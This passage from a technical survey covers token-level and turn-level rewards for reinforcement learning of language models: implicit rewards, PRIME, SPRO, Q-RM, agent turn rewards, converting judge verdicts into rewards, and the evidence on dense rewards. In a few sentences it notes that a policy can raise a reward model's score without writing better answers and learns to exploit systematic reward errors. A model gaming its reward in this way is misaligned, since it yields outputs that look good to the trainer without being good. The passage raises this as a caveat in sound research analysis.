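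$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{\text{endings } z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t}) \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}$$

The reference probabilities cancel, and the remaining probabilities sum to one. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over possible endings, somewhere between the ordinary mean and the maximum. The reward for a token is the change in this average:

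$$r_t = q_t - q_{t-1} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that has probability 0.3 under the reference model gets a reward of about +0.035 if its probability under the trained model is 0.6, and about −0.055 if that probability is 0.1.

The identity is exact, but it holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the token rewards are consistent with the model's own score for the whole response. Whether that score reflects correctness depends on the training, which never checks the value of a single token against a label, so the evidence for the method is empirical. In best-of-N selection on MATH, Yuan and colleagues found that the implicit reward beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, and that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve it further. The survey *A Survey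 of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists other ways to do without step labels, such as FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer was correct.

### PRIME: learning token rewards during training

Outcome labels are a by-product of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so an implicit reward model can keep learning while the policy does. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built this into a method called PRIME. The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one language model. In each cycle, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and a program checks the answers or runs the tests. The system discards prompts that are too easy or too hard, then updates the reward model with a cross-entropy loss on the results. The token rewards and the outcome reward together produce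 the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$:

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\left[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\right] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, $r_\phi$ is the implicit token reward, $\bar r_\phi(y^j)$ is its average over response $j$, $r_o$ is the outcome reward and $\gamma$ discounts later tokens. Each baseline is the average for the other responses to the same prompt. If the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, the outcome part is about +0.67 for the right answers and −0.67 for the wrong ones. The token part then raises or lowers this value for individual tokens.

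Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same algorithm using only the outcome reward, starting both runs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. PRIME reached the same training reward in 2.5 times fewer steps, and its final reward was 6.9 percent higher. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0 on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, up from 28.8 before reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 36.9 for the outcome-only run, but the seven scores it lists average 38.1, so PRIME's advantage is about 3 points rather than 4. The two runs tied on AIME 2024, the hardest of the mathematics contests, and PRIME led on the other six benchmarks.

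The continual updates matter because they keep the reward model's training data close to what the policy currently writes. Implicit rewards may need this more than most, since they performed so badly on reworded answers in Razin's experiments. In PRIME, a reward model initialized from the same checkpoint as the policy and updated continually did better than one first trained separately on extra rollouts.

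PRIME still needs a second trainable network. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, drop it and compute the ratio from the policy itself. Their method, SPRO, adds up the log-ratios to token $t$ and compares the total with that of other responses to the same prompt at the same position:

$$\tilde R_{i,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,j} \mid y_{i,<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,j} \mid y_{i,<j})}, \qquad A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \tilde R_{i,t} - \operatorname{mean}_{i'}\big(\tilde R_{i',t}\big)$$

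The mean covers only responses long enough to have a token at that position. PRIME pools the rewards from all positions, which Wu and colleagues regard as a source of bias. They report that SPRO's test accuracy was 12.9 percent higher than GRPO's and 7.2 percent higher than PRIME's. SPRO matched GRPO's performance with 29 percent of GRPO's GPU hours, and PRIME's performance with 15 percent of PRIME's GPU hours.

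It is less clear why SPRO should work. The ratio measures how far training has already moved the policy on each token, so the method reinforces earlier changes whether or not they were right, and only the outcome term adds new information about correctness. The usual KL penalty, by contrast, subtracts the same ratio from the reward to limit this drift.

*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (Chen, Wang and Yan, 2026) instead takes the ratio from a separate copy of the policy. It trains the copy hard on one batch of rollouts, often for dozens of updates, and uses the copy's log-ratio to the old policy as the advantage for each token. A clipped, PPO-style update then moves the policy toward the copy. The policy performs at least as well as the copy while staying much closer to its starting point.

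### Q-RM: a discriminative model for tokens

A probability ratio comes from a model of which words are likely, and likely words are not always good ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, illustrate the problem with a grade-school problem in which the implicit reward gave its largest values to line breaks and overlooked the dollar amounts that decided the answer. Their alternative, Q-RM, outputs a number $Z_t$ for each token in its context and has no reference model. It learns from pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, with $N$ and $M$ tokens:

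$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} Z_t(y_c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} Z_t(y_r)\right] - \gamma\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the average token score in place of a single score and a constant margin $\gamma$. Chen and colleagues show that $Z_t$ ranks tokens as the expected future reward would, assuming the best policy is almost certain of every token. The loss constrains only the averages, so it would be just as low if the model put the whole difference on the last token. The scores become local only because the network has to find patterns that hold across thousands of pairs, such as wrong amounts that occur only in rejected answers.

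The main experiments used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the reward model for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient without a critic. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Reward source | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 63.1 | 27.6 | 63.1 | 27.6 |
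| Outcome reward model | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| Implicit reward from DPO | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 34.5 |

Q-RM also needed about a twelfth as many training samples as the outcome reward model to reach the same accuracy on GSM8K. Yet it was less accurate than either alternative at ranking complete responses, another case in which the reward model that was better for training was worse for selecting responses. On MATH, the policy peaked at 31.6 percent with Q-RM and 28.2 percent with a process reward model trained on PRM800K, although the two reward models learned from different solutions.

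The baselines were weak, since the outcome reward model with PPO on MATH left the policy slightly worse than before training, and none of the runs rewarded the policy directly for a correct final answer. The results on chat were less consistent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response, Q-RM had the highest win rate with REINFORCE, at 29.3 percent. But with PPO it reached only 27.2 percent, compared with 28.9 percent for an older token-level method.

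### Spreading one score over many tokens

An ordinary scalar reward model contains some information about tokens even if it has only ever scored whole responses. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, extract it with a backward pass, which computes how sensitive the score is to each input token. From this they estimate $d_t$, the amount by which the score would rise if the policy made token $t$ more likely. The response's GRPO advantage $A$ then becomes

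$$\tilde A_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\, \operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{A\, d_t}{\tau}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights can be. The weights are positive and average 1. In a good response, the tokens that helped most get the largest share of the reinforcement. In a bad one, the tokens that hurt most get the largest share of the penalty.

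This method needs no new labels or additional reward model, but it cannot reproduce the credits from the worked example because it can only reduce the penalty on a token in a failed response, never give it positive credit. The reward model must also use the same tokenizer as the policy, because the calculation matches their vocabularies entry by entry. Hu and colleagues tested the method on general instructions with two versions each of Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and it beat plain GRPO in all four settings. Three of the four measures were chat benchmarks. The fourth was the score from the reward model used in training, which a policy could raise without writing better answers.

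### Turns in agent tasks

An agent acts over many turns, and a tool, a simulated world or a user replies after each one. A single reward at the end has to cover many decisions. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix real software projects. With at most 10 tool calls per attempt, training did not improve the 3 percent success rate, but with 40 calls it raised the rate from 4 to 22 percent. Such tasks evidently need long attempts, which make it harder to tell from the final result which actions mattered. Luck in the replies also affects the result. An agent may search sensibly but fail because the search engine returned nothing useful, and an outcome reward would penalize every query.

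Dividing an attempt into turns is easy, since a turn ends when the agent submits its action. Wang and Ammanabrolu put the reward $r_k$ for turn $k$ on the token that ends it:

$$r_k^{\,i} = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if token } i \text{ ends turn } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Algorithms such as PPO then carry each reward back to the tokens that led up to it. In these experiments, the turn rewards came from the environment, not from a reward model. They sped up training, but its performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm.

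Plain GRPO has no obvious place for turn rewards, because it compares whole attempts. A direct extension would compare turn $k$ of each attempt with turn $k$ of the others:

$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}_{j}(r_{j,k})}{\operatorname{std}_{j}(r_{j,k})}$$

Comparing actions from the same turn across attempts is fair for the first turn, when every attempt starts from the same prompt. By the fifth turn, one agent may be reading the right file while another is still looking for it, so their fifth actions respond to different situations. Comparing those actions partly rewards or punishes what happened earlier.

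Implicit rewards extend to turns more neatly. Adding up the log-ratios of the tokens that the agent wrote in a turn gives the turn a reward,

$$R_k = \beta \sum_{t \in \text{turn } k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

which is the change in $q_t$ over the turn. The tool's replies do not upset the derivation, because they are equally probable whichever model is acting and so cancel. Outcome labels for complete attempts are therefore enough to train such a reward, though the sum tends to be larger in size for turns with more text.

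Another approach is to give the critic information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a critic to score each turn using information available only during training. For example, a critic with access to the finished program the user wants could immediately judge whether a question about date formats was worth asking. The critic isn't needed after training, so the agent can then run without this information. SWEET-RL was tested on ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with a simulated user on backend code or a web page design. It improved success and win rates by 6 percentage points over the best competing algorithms.

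A language model can also label individual turns to train a reward model. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses the reasoning model QwQ-32B to do this for agents that search for documents before answering. The researchers labelled 50 attempts themselves and agreed with the model on 84 percent of steps. A second audit compared QwQ-32B's labels with a frontier model's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for passages of reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether the text added anything new and useful. Reasoning passages made up a tenth of the audited steps, so their low kappa had little effect on overall agreement.

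Some properties of an action can be checked without a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines a contract for each operation that the model can call, based on the operation's declared input and output types. A program checks the contract at every step, without labels or a reward model that could be exploited. This check can confirm that a call had the right form, but a well-formed search for the wrong thing would pass.

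### Judging a part before the end

Turns, steps and tokens meet the practical requirements in different ways:

| Unit | Where a part ends | Usual source of labels | What is known before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Where the agent waits for a reply | The environment, final outcomes, or a language model's marks | Whether the action ran; often not whether it was useful |
| Step | At a line break or another marker | Human marks, sampled continuations, or a proof checker | Whether the step is valid, and the chance of success from there |
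| Token | At every token | Outcomes or preferences for whole responses | Only the reward model's own estimate |

Scoring steps depends on the policy writing in a regular format, though steps seem like the natural unit for reasoning. Cui and colleagues point out that reasoning does not come in clearly separated steps, and that a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach. A correctness label would penalize such a step. Scoring progress handles it better in principle, because ruling out an approach that doesn't work raises the chance of success, but only if the prover that writes the continuations uses that information.

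Every method that estimates a chance of success also needs a clear definition of success. A program can quickly check eight continuations of a mathematics solution, but a person or a model would have to grade eight continuations of an essay, and the value of a slow opening paragraph may depend on an ending that the policy has not yet written. Training on preference pairs, as Q-RM does, avoids this problem by comparing finished texts, but the network then has to learn from the comparison alone which words made the difference.

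## From a verdict to a reward number

A policy update needs a number for every rollout, and in GRPO the numbers within a group must differ or the policy learns nothing from that group. A scalar head outputs these numbers directly. A generative reward model writes text such as "Yes", "7 out of 10" or "Response A is better", which the training system has to convert into a reward. With the same reward model, one conversion method can lead to a clearly better policy than another.

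The crudest conversion gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so most of the rollouts in a group tie. Asking for a score out of ten helps less than expected, because judges use only a few of the scores. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of machine translation often gave the top score to several translations of very different quality.

### Four conversions

A judge that writes "Yes" also assigned some probability to "No". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict:

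$$r = \frac{P_{\text{Yes}}}{P_{\text{Yes}} + P_{\text{No}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{Yes}}$ and $P_{\text{No}}$ are the two totals at the point where the judge gives its verdict. The result can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so exact ties are rare unless the judge is certain.

For a judge that scores on a scale from 1 to $K$, the equivalent is the expected score, which weights each score by its probability:

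$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{K} s \, p(s)$$

Taking only a judge's most likely score discards the rest of the score distribution, as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out. Suppose a judge gives one response a score of 6, 7 or 8 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and another response the same scores with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 7.3 and 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the most likely score with the expected score for four judges, and the expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama 3.1 8B scored responses from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 35 percent of RewardBench pairs. The expected score picked the better response in 69 percent of those ties.

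A pairwise judge gives no score for a single response, but the system can count wins. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the rollouts in a group, the win rate of rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y_i$ to $y_j$ and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the judge can compare every rollout with the same fixed reference responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$, called anchors:

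$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, combine the probability and the anchor in a method called Pairwise-RL. As with GRAM, a direct-verdict judge compares the rollout $y$ with one reference $y^*$ in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the rollout is better:

$$r(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,p(\text{first is better} \mid y, y^*) + p(\text{second is better} \mid y^*, y)\,\right]$$

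Averaging over both orders offsets any preference for the response in a particular position. If the rollout is identical to the reference, the reward is exactly 0.5.

Pairwise-RL trained an in-house 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 52.3 on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO with a conventional scalar reward model. Results on public benchmarks varied, with a gain of 3 points on hard science questions and a loss of 1.5 points on coding.

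The choice of reference mattered almost as much. In tests on a smaller model, the references were responses from the starting policy, and a scalar reward model picked the best of $n$ samples. The trained policy averaged 39.2 with a single random sample as the reference, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. Even using the worst of five gave 40.1, better than a random sample. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower score with random samples to their varying quality from prompt to prompt, which makes a reward of 0.5 mean something different each time. They attribute the decline beyond 30 to the scalar model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it chooses among more samples.

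### Why probabilities saturate after reasoning

The verdict probability suits a direct-verdict judge, whose uncertainty all appears in one token. A reasoning judge has usually reached its conclusion before it gets to the verdict. Suppose that 70 percent of the chains of reasoning $v$ it might write end by accepting a response, and that "Yes" then has a probability of 0.99. After the other chains, "Yes" has a probability of 0.01. Over all chains, the probability is

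$$p(\text{Yes}) = \sum_v p(v)\, p(\text{Yes} \mid v) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \approx 0.70$$

But a single judgement yields either 0.99 or 0.01, not 0.70. The uncertainty is in which chain the judge samples, and the verdict token only repeats that chain's conclusion.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured this for *RRC* with a pointwise reasoning judge trained on HelpSteer3. The probability of a positive verdict was below 0.1 for 42 percent of responses, above 0.9 for 46 percent, and in between for only 12 percent. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the same effect in judges that wrote only a brief explanation. When GPT-4o named the better of two responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict distribution averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

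Removing the reasoning restores the spread and often makes scoring more accurate. With expected scores, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B scored responses one at a time, dropping the explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7 to 79.3 percent. But most of the smaller judges were less accurate without an explanation when choosing the better of two responses. One of them, Prometheus 2 7B, fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent on another set of human preferences when it had to answer immediately. None of these judges had special training in long reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges such as RM-R1.

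### What ranking does to the advantages

Suppose a group has four rollouts, A to D, ordered from best to worst. A reasoning judge accepts the first three with near certainty and rejects the last. A pairwise judge ranks all four correctly.

| Rollout | Probability of "Yes" | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.58 | 3 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
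| D | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

With probabilities, the policy learns to avoid D but learns nothing about the difference between A and C. With win counts, A gets three times the advantage of B, and C becomes less likely instead of more likely.

Ranking also distorts the reward. When the judge's preferences are consistent, four rollouts always have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the gaps between them are large or trivial. Win counts in that case don't reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that they do. If A, B and C are equally good, the ranking creates differences that the policy then trains on. It also eliminates GRPO's silent groups, including those where the rollouts really were equal. Anchors preserve more information about the gaps, because two rollouts of similar quality tend to beat the same anchors and so tie.

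Win counts within a group also can't show whether the policy is improving, because every group of four averages 1.5 wins per rollout throughout training. Wins against fixed anchors do rise as the policy improves, until it beats all of them and the rollouts tie again.

### Cycles of preference

A pairwise judge such as GRAM can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests for such cycles by having a judge compare three models' responses to the same instruction. *ELSPR* (2025) cites evidence that even GPT-4 produces many such cycles, and that six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

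Ranking loses its benefit when the comparisons form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, the win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0. The advantages are then +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, the same as with the saturated probabilities.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues resolve cycles with the Kemeny rule from voting theory. The judge compares each pair several times, and the system looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. For example, if each pair gets eight votes, A might beat B by 7 to 1, B beat C by 6 to 2, and C beat A by 5 to 3. The best ranking is then A > B > C, which contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. The next best, C > A > B, contradicts 10.

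Finding the best ranking is slow for large groups, so the system uses a shortcut. It accepts results in order from most to least lopsided and rejects any that would complete a cycle. For example, if it has already accepted A over B and B over C, it rejects C over A. Leaving out this correction lowered the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and by 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Anchors avoid cycles because the judge never compares two rollouts directly. The rollouts' win counts always produce a ranking, although some will tie.

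### Ranking-based rewards in training

*RRC* (ranking-based reward construction) tests these conversions in reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3. They then used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt.

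In the baseline conversion, the judge compared each rollout with the current policy's most probable response, and the reward was the probability that the rollout was better. The ranking rewards counted wins against either the other seven rollouts or eight anchors written by a fixed reference policy. The table shows results for policies that reasoned before answering. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench measure the quality of chat responses, and MATH-500 measures the percentage of math problems solved.

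| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | WildBench, 8B reward model | MATH-500, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 30.5 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 31.4 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 36.4 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
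| Generative, anchors with eight votes each | 37.5 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

The 3B generative model had a large lead in ranking, but with its probabilities as rewards, the trained policy led by 0.9 points. Counting wins within the group instead raised the lead to 5.9 points with the same judge. A Qwen2.5 7B policy showed a similar pattern, scoring 27.8 with the scalar model, 30.9 with probabilities and 33.2 with wins within the group.

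The ranking rewards also use more judgements per rollout, so the team gave the probability method the same number. Averaging the probabilities from repeated judgements should recover the 0.70 in the example above, but the policy trained this way reached only 30.1 on AlpacaEval 2. A majority vote reached 32.8, still well below 36.4. Repeating a comparison reduces its noise but measures the rollout against only one opponent, which may explain why the extra computation helped little. On MATH-500, the difference between the majority vote and wins within the group was only 0.4 points.

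Only the generative reward models learned from the human rationales in HelpSteer3, so their comparison with the discriminative models is not quite even. This difference can't explain the gain from ranking, because the probability and ranking rewards used the same generative judge. Language models graded the chat benchmarks, with GPT-5 as the final judge, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences, but the improvement on MATH-500 doesn't depend on such preferences.

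A more serious gap is that Wang, Zhu and colleagues never converted the scalar model's scores into ranks. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) did this in *GOPO* with a scalar Skywork model. GOPO sorts the rollouts in a group by score and gives them evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. Policies of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way usually beat policies trained with ordinary GRPO for the same number of steps, and they reached GRPO's final validation reward sooner. Part of the speed may come from larger updates, since the mean squared advantage for eight rollouts is about 1.7 in GOPO and 1 in GRPO. Choi and colleagues note that their policies also drift faster from the starting model. Even so, some of the gain in *RRC* could come from ranking itself, which might have helped a scalar model too.

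### A second test, and an exception

*RankBuffer* (2026) repeats the comparison with a different judge. The policy is Qwen3 8B, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judges its responses using rubrics written for each prompt. Scores are averaged over four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, and the starting policy's average was 35.0.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls during training |
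|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 for each rollout | 53.1 | 31,000 |
| Wins within the group | 57.7 | 104,000 |
| Wins against seven fixed anchors | 51.6 | 219,000 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 37,000 |

Wins within the group again did best, but fixed anchors did worse than plain scores. These anchors came from an existing dataset of model responses instead of a reference policy, so this wasn't an exact replication. The anchors were probably too easy to beat. *RankBuffer*'s own method keeps a ranked list of anchors for each prompt and adds new ones from the policy's rollouts. By the end of training, responses that had beaten every earlier anchor made up 82 percent of the top tenth of the lists. A fixed list would have put many of those responses in a tie. Freezing *RankBuffer*'s list after the first pass through the data lowered the average from 57.3 to 55.0.

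The same Qwen model provided the training rewards and graded the benchmarks. The scores therefore show how well each conversion conveys that judge's preferences to the policy, but are weaker evidence that the responses improved by other standards.

Judging responses one at a time can also work if the judge is trained to do it. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise reasoning judge on ordinary preference pairs. The judge scores the chosen and rejected responses several times each, without seeing them together. A judgement of the chosen response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and a judgement of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the chosen response's average. On two benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 77.1, compared with 77.7 for a pairwise judge and 71.6 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the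 same data. The pointwise judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2 percent of benchmark pairs, and averaging eight judgements reduced this to 0.5 percent.

Song and colleagues then used the judge to train Qwen2.5 7B, which started at 47.9 percent on a set of exam questions. With one judgement per rollout, the policy reached 54.0 percent, more than with the pairwise Reward Reasoning Model or a scalar Skywork model. Averaging four judgements took about as much compute as pairwise judging and raised the score to 56.6 percent, higher than with RM-R1. So a generative model can provide a useful reward without comparing responses, at least on questions like these.

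### What the judging costs

A reasoning judge may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens per judgement, while a scalar model needs a single forward pass. Comparing responses multiplies this computation. The table counts judgements per prompt, assuming one vote per comparison and one order of presentation.

| Method | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Score each rollout alone | 8 | 64 |
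| Compare each rollout with four others | 32 | 256 |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 2,016 |
| Compare each rollout with eight anchors | 64 | 512 |

Comparing every pair of $m$ rollouts takes $m(m-1)/2$ judgements, so doubling the group size roughly quadruples the number of judgements. Wang, Zhu and colleagues mistakenly describe this growth as proportional to $m \log m$, and present anchors as a way to use fewer judgements. Anchors do so only if there are fewer than $(m-1)/2$ of them. Their main experiments used eight rollouts and eight anchors, which required more than twice as many judgements as comparing every pair would have.

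Their training times don't reflect this. Training took 8.2 hours with the 8B scalar model, 10.5 with probability rewards, 13.2 with wins within the group and 10.6 with anchors. The paper doesn't explain why the run with more judgements finished sooner. The overall increase was modest because eight copies of the judge ran in parallel while the policy trained. The difference is larger when measured in tokens. In *RankBuffer*'s experiments, the judge processed 25 million tokens when it scored rollouts one at a time and 201 million when it compared every pair.

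Several methods reduce the number of judgements. *RankBuffer* places each rollout in its ranked list with one judgement and compares rollouts directly only if they land in the same gap between anchors. This used 89 million tokens and lowered the average score by 0.4 points. Judging took 210 seconds per training step with Song and colleagues' pointwise judge, compared with 560 seconds with RM-R1. Training the judge took 22 hours longer, but training the policy took 61 hours less.

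The judge can also read the whole group at once and write one comparison that scores every response. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to do this for translations. On a set of difficult idioms and slang, it scored the expert translation above a model's in 74 percent of pairs, compared with 59 percent for a Bradley-Terry model and 38 percent for a generative judge that scored each translation alone. Random scoring would get 45 percent rather than 50, because ties count as errors. However, the prompt grows with the group, and the researchers trained the judge on groups of only two to four translations.

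### Verifiers at equal compute

If a generative judge is more accurate but slower, a fair comparison should make use of the time the faster model saves. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for selecting answers, without training the policy. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote many solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, and a verifier helped choose the final answer. The total budget covered both writing and checking, so a faster verifier left more for additional solutions.

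The discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and a scalar head. The generative verifier, Heimdall, had 32 billion parameters and wrote out its reasoning. Writing 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds on one GPU. The discriminative verifier scored them in 1.7 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to check all of them twice. Heimdall was slower partly because it had about 20 times as many parameters.

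With 32 solutions per problem, choosing the one the scalar verifier scored highest gave the right answer 60.8 percent of the time, while choosing the most common answer was right 66.6 percent of the time. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. For each distinct answer, the system averaged the verifier's scores and subtracted a penalty if few solutions had reached that answer. This raised accuracy to 69.1 percent.

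This combination was compared with Heimdall, a generative verifier that used the same kind of penalty. At a budget of 13.8 minutes per problem, the scalar verifier was ahead by 15.3 percentage points, and at 15.7 minutes by 2.8 points. Beyond 22.5 minutes, Heimdall did better, because extra solutions added little by then and the time was better spent on more careful checking.

Extra rollouts can make up for a weak verifier when selecting an answer, because correct solutions tend to agree. In training, however, a systematic error in the reward affects every rollout, and the policy learns to exploit it. The combined method also needs short answers that a program can group and count, so it cannot work for essays or chat responses, where no two rollouts are the same.

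## Whether dense rewards teach more

The argument for dense rewards is that they can give the good and bad steps of a response different credit, whereas an outcome reward gives them all the same credit. If the dense reward's estimates are accurate enough, a policy trained on it should improve more for the same effort. Each part of this argument holds only under certain conditions. "Effort" also needs a definition, because many comparisons count training updates, and an update with step scores can take many times as much compute as one without them.

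### What an outcome reward already teaches

GRPO does give every token of a rollout the same credit, but training averages over many rollouts. In the earlier example of a three-step solution, the policy's chance of success was 0.5 at the start and 0.75 once it had set up the right equation. Three quarters of the rollouts that contain this equation therefore succeed. With a baseline of 0.5, those rollouts get an advantage of +0.5 and the failures get −0.5. The average for the equation is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.25, exactly the credit that a perfect dense reward would give it. The same is true of any step $a_t$ that follows the text $s_t$:

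$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - V(s_t) \mid s_t, a_t\right] = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward, and $V$ and $Q$ are the policy's chances of success before and after the step. So on average, an outcome reward already teaches what a measure of the policy's own progress would. The dense reward's advantage is lower noise. A single rollout gives a value of either +0.5 or −0.5, and the average takes about 12 rollouts to reach two standard errors above zero. PPO's critic already removes some of this noise, so the argument for dense rewards is stronger against GRPO than against PPO.

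Averaging stops working when success is too rare. If a policy must get 20 steps right and gets each one right half the time, about one rollout in a million succeeds, so almost every group of rollouts has no successes and gives the policy nothing to learn from. With a reward for each step, the policy can learn the steps one by one. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that uses outcome rewards may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the base model.

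Dense rewards can greatly improve learning on a real problem. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one competition problem that it solved in 4 percent of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10 percent, while partial credit for reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92 percent. The conditions were ideal because the researchers knew the solution and chose the five results for this problem. In another version, they first trained the model away from the right answer until it never gave it. Reinforcement learning with partial credit then taught the model some of the intermediate results, but it still never solved the problem.

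Partial credit can also lead a policy to stop improving before its answers are fully correct. In a second task, the policy had to reproduce a film quotation exactly. Qwen3 1.7B did so in 0.5 percent of attempts before training, in 10 percent after training with a reward for exact matches, and in nearly 50 percent after training with a reward for closeness to the quotation. But when training started from a version that already succeeded in 14 percent of attempts, the exact-match reward worked better, raising the success rate to 99 percent. Clay and colleagues suggest that the closeness reward gave too little extra credit for a perfect match.

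### Adding rewards without changing the goal

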